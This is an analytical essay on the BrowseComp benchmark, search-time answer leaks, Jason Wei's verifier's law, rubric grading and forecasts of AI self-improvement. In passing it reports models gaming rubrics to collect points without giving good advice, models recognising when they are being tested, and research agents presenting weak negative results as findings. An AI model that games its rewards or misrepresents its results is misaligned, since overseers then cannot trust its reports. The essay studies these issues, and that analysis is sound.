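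Pham and colleagues also found that more test-time compute brought no reliable gain for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models, whose scores often levelled off or fell early. Their test is hard for a different reason than BrowseComp-Plus, so the two results need not conflict. More searches give a model more chances to find a page that is hard to locate, but if it has already found several pages that disagree, they may just add another. The evidence for a plateau is limited because the test has only 111 questions. The margin of error on a score near 43 percent is about 9 points either way, enough to hide a modest improvement.

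### Leaked answers

Answers to tests other than GAIA have also leaked online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such leaks on six medical tests, but not on BrowseComp. On the worst-affected test, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent. This increase is smaller than the share of questions with leaked answers because the agent would have answered many of them correctly anyway.

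BrowseComp has also leaked. Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detection system found three more "unintended solutions", lowering the model's best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more and lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. It also blocked the leaks and re-ran eleven suspect questions from a multi-agent test of Opus 4.6, and the model still got eight right. Both corrections link to an Anthropic post on evaluation awareness in BrowseComp, meaning a model's recognition that it is taking a test.

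These corrections are small, but they count only what the first detection system missed, and Anthropic rechecked only its best single-agent set-up. A laboratory that checks less carefully for leaks will report a higher score. The leading models are less than a point apart, so this could decide which ranks first.

### The comparison with programming contests

According to InfoQ, OpenAI compared BrowseComp to programming competitions, which it called an "incomplete but useful" test of coding agents, and conceded that BrowseComp doesn't cover everything real users ask for. Because each question must have one short, indisputable answer, the test can't measure whether a model writes a good long report or notices that a request is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged the first limitation with SimpleQA, writing that it was an open question whether accuracy on short answers carries over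 to long ones.

OpenAI's results support both parts of the description. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4 percent on BrowseComp but 43.2 percent on the company's internal set of management consulting tasks, so finding obscure facts is not enough for that work. Yet OpenAI's models rank in nearly the same order on the two tests. Sol is first and the mid-priced Terra second on both, while GPT-5.5 and the cheaper Luna switch places. BrowseComp therefore seems to measure something useful beyond the ability to find trivia, although four models from one company are weak evidence.

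A correct answer on BrowseComp is weaker evidence of skill than a passing program in a programming contest. A contest program has to work on inputs its author hasn't seen, so it is very unlikely to pass by luck. BrowseComp accepts a correct answer whether the model researched it, remembered it, guessed it or got it from a leak. Contests also set new problems each time, while BrowseComp's questions have been the same since April 2025.

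Writing new questions would fix most of the leaks with a modest amount of work. SealQA's questions took a little over an hour each to write and review. At that rate, replacing all 1,266 BrowseComp questions would take one person about eight months.

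## Wei's views on what research agents can and cannot do

Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* discusses why AI learns some tasks sooner than others. It uses questions from BrowseComp, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, as an example. The essay is his fullest statement on the subject, and he returned to it in a talk at Stanford the same year.

### Verifier's law

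Asymmetry of verification is the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard its result is to check. Answering a BrowseComp question can take hundreds of websites, but checking an answer takes far fewer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. Wei puts essay writing in this group because fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

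Besides linking ease of checking to ease of training, verifier's law makes a second claim: AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. Wei breaks "easy to check" down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
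5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, not just sort them into right and wrong.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where checks that are quick and need few resources let developers score more attempts, and accurate checks make each score more informative. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement and reject overlaps, so this problem meets all five conditions. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

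In another version of the essay, published with *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei calls the claim "verifier's rule". That name suits it better, since checkability has no unit that would make the relationship exact. He also distinguishes his claim from P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. He makes no claim about how much computation a solution takes. He extends the rule to physical tasks, such as finding a better catalyst, provided someone builds a way to measure the results quickly and at scale.

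Wei's evidence for the law is fairly thin. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks are therefore nearly all easy to check, so their history can't show that AI learns hard-to-check tasks more slowly. The second part of the law is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible to solve. A better test would be to give a model the same amount of training on tasks of similar difficulty and vary only the quality of the checking.

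### One fact and one long report

Wei doesn't apply the five conditions to Deep Research, so this comparison is an inference from his essay. Suppose a user asks how many couples married in Busan, South Korea, in 1983, and then asks for a long report on why the number has changed since.

| Condition | The 1983 figure | The report |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Official statistics give one number | Demographers may disagree about the causes |
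| Speed | A program compares the answer with a stored one | Someone has to read the sources behind dozens of statements |
| Scale | Thousands of answers at once | Practical only if a language model does the grading |
| Low noise | Good, though a lucky guess also scores | Worse, since graders disagree and overlook omissions |
| Continuous reward | None: the number is right or wrong | Possible, if the grader has a rubric |

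The figure does better on the first four conditions, but the report may do better on the fifth. An agent that opens the right statistical table but reads off the wrong year scores zero, the same as one that invents a number. Wei addresses this by averaging the right-or-wrong scores over many questions, which gives a model a finely graded score but still doesn't rank two wrong answers to the same question.

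An average OpenAI report in *DeepResearchEval* contained about 46 checkable statements. A person who spent five minutes checking each one would need almost four hours, while the agent takes at most half an hour to write a report.

OpenAI was more optimistic when it launched Deep Research, saying that clear citations make each output "easy to reference and verify". That claim is reasonable for a single sentence with a good link, but not for omissions like those FutureSearch found. OpenAI also described the product as particularly effective at finding niche information that would otherwise require visiting many websites. If Wei is right, training should improve performance most on this kind of task.

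### The Stanford talk

Verifier's law was the second of three ideas Wei presented to the Stanford AI Club in 2025. The first was that intelligence is becoming a commodity. According to the summary *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, he argued that once a model can do something at all, the cost of doing it falls quickly. One reason is that reasoning models can use more test-time compute on hard questions and less on easy ones, so developers don't have to keep making the models bigger.

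Browsing agents extend this to public information. Fighter's World reports the Busan question as an example from the talk in *Rationally Understanding AI Capability Limits*. A person might need hours to find the right Korean database, but an agent can do it in minutes. Wei expects the cost of finding such facts to approach zero.

If everyone can look up public information almost for free, knowing something that isn't public becomes a bigger advantage. *AI in 2025*, another summary of the talk, gives the example of knowing about a product before it reaches the market. The antitrust lawyer in Lee's test wanted paid databases, which fits this prediction.

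Wei also expects easier access to knowledge to open up fields such as coding and personal health. He said a doctor might hesitate to discuss an experiment with nasal breathing, whereas ChatGPT will summarise the medical literature immediately. I think this overlooks the difficulty of checking the summary, because a patient lacks the training that helps a doctor judge whether it is right. A beginner who asks for code is better off, because running the program will reveal at least some of the mistakes.

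The third idea is that AI has a "jagged edge", meaning that its abilities differ greatly from task to task and improve at different rates. Wei expects the fastest progress on tasks that are digital, easy for people and rich in data. A single clear metric can make up for a shortage of data, because a model can then generate its own training data, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He expects slow progress in plumbing, hairdressing and translation into languages with few speakers.

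The venture capital firm behind Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* argues that the second and third ideas are really one, because AI is good at whatever is easy to check. One of Wei's own examples suggests otherwise. Tlingit, a Native American language, has about 500 speakers. A fluent speaker could check a short translation in seconds, but there is very little Tlingit text for a model to learn from. (Founder Collective could reply that 500 people can't check millions of translations, so the task fails the condition of scale as well.)

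Founder Collective also objects that Wei neglects tasks whose results take years to check, such as venture investments. This is a little unfair, since the essay lists speed of checking as a condition and discusses the diet that would take years to test. But the point matters for research agents, because a company that asks for a report on which market to enter can check the report's figures within a week but may not learn for years whether the recommendation was good.

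### Making a report checkable

Even some of Wei's examples of easy checking are harder to check than they look. He writes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that strangers are unable to read private messages. An engineer can usually confirm a reported security hole quickly, but confirming that there are no holes means considering every way an attacker might get in. Similarly, it is much easier to confirm that one citation in a research report is wrong than that the report omits nothing important.

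Wei argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to grade, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a coding problem. He admits that preparation sometimes helps only partly. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would let a grader check many answers quickly, but the grader would still have to look up any player who wasn't on it.

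For long answers, the preparation can be a rubric. HealthBench, the medical test that Wei co-wrote, uses a language model to check each response against doctors' criteria. As an invented example, a rubric for a message about sudden chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms. A response that does only the first would get 10 out of 13.

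This turns one large judgment into several small ones. The grader can score many responses quickly and at the same time, and the points provide a continuous reward, which a right-or-wrong answer does not. The doctors still have to agree, but only once, when they write the criteria.

Rubrics are noisy because they cover only what their writers thought of, so a model can learn to collect the points without giving good advice. If the chest pain rubric has no penalty for length, for instance, training might produce responses that list every possible symptom and bury the instruction to call an ambulance. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that people have called setting rewards for broader tasks a "dark art", and that it takes a lot of testing even in clear-cut cases.

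Writing a rubric for a research report also requires knowing the subject well enough to list what a good report must contain, which may mean doing much of the research first. That work can be worthwhile in training, where developers use the same task many times, but it makes less sense for a user who wants one report. Wei's move to Mercor, which pays specialists to write such criteria, is consistent with a belief that rubrics for training are worth a lot of money.

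Yegon Kim's blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* discusses the gap between training and use. Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own test, like the hexagons, from problems that developers can check only because they have the answer key. Someone who asks the model a new question of the second kind has no key. Kim argues that without one, checking the answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as solving it.

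Training with a key can still help on new questions, because the model keeps the self-correction habits it learned. Kim also suggests that agents can create checks as they work, for example by writing test cases from a user's instructions and searching for a program that passes them. A browsing agent could similarly list the claims in its draft and look for a second source for each. It would be harder to devise a check for whether the draft answers the question the user should have asked.

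### Will AI improve itself gradually?

Wei's ideas about checking also apply to whether agents could take over the work of building better AI. In a social media post from mid-2025, he gave three reasons for predicting that AI self-improvement would be "extremely gradual", probably taking a decade, rather than a "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden leap far beyond human abilities.

- Models won't go straight from being unable to train their successors to doing it expertly. If GPT-5 could train GPT-6, its first attempts would waste far more time and computing than human researchers do.
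- Some abilities are harder to improve than others. A model might first learn to fix its style or simple factual errors, later its maths and coding, and much later its Tlingit.
- Science depends on experiments. If reading and theory were enough, the best AI researchers would be the people who had read the most papers, but the field's leaders are "ruthlessly empirical". Even a brilliant agent has to wait for its experiments to finish.

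Wei's work on Deep Research illustrates the last reason. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he describes spending a month revisiting decisions he had made on instinct while working on the agent. He tested each one's effect separately, a method called ablation, and wrote that this taught him what type of reinforcement learning works well.

Waiting for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. If researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments, an AI that did the first half instantly would only double their pace. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has similarly argued that faster coding can raise output only so far when the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

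However, Wei allows that a very capable agent might design experiments two or even five times better than the best human researchers. If that meant reaching the same finding with a fifth as many experiments, ten years of progress could take two. Wei would call this an acceleration, not a fast takeoff, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a fast takeoff. His argument is also stronger for medicine than for AI, because a cancer trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, while many AI experiments run entirely on computers and finish sooner with more chips.

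AI research tasks also vary widely in how easy they are to check. There is a clear score for making a small model train faster, but not for choosing a question worth a year of work. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the kind of work that is harder to check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

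This fits the jagged edge well. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks that are scored automatically, such as speeding up the training of a small model. Without such a score, the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

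It fits the argument about experiments less well. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so waiting didn't hold them back. They didn't lack criticism either. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Being able to check the work didn't enable them to do it well, at least within six days.

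Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

Another of Wei's notes suggests a different reason for caution about the result. He calls AI research a "max-performance domain", in which a researcher can fail at dozens of projects and still succeed with one important result every few years. By that standard, an agent could fail most of the time and still be valuable, since a company can run thousands of copies. But someone would have to find the one good paper among thousands, with no known correct answers to check them against.

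METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at a company where people and AI work together. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

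These estimates are rough. Anthropic's benchmark index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The two studies are compatible. An agent that can do the engineering but has poor research judgment will do badly alone but still save a lot of time for a team that supplies the judgment. METR's main estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where Wei would expect the fastest gains, so abilities that are harder to measure may be improving more slowly. They do still seem to be improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found progress on hard-to-score tasks as well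 as on those with checkable answers.

Mowshowitz's conclusion is much harder to reconcile with Wei's view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reads METR's assessment as showing no observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He writes that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors, may be less than a year away. Wei may have shortened his own timeline too. *AI in 2025* reports that he told the Stanford audience AI research could be automated by 2027. That doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, since automated research could still have to wait for experiments.

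A doubling is well within the kind of acceleration Wei said he expected. His prediction depends on whether the pace keeps rising. If it stays at twice the old rate, progress that would have taken ten years will take five. If it instead doubles every year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, the same progress will take two and a half years. METR's data cover only about one year of faster progress, too little to tell which path Anthropic is on.
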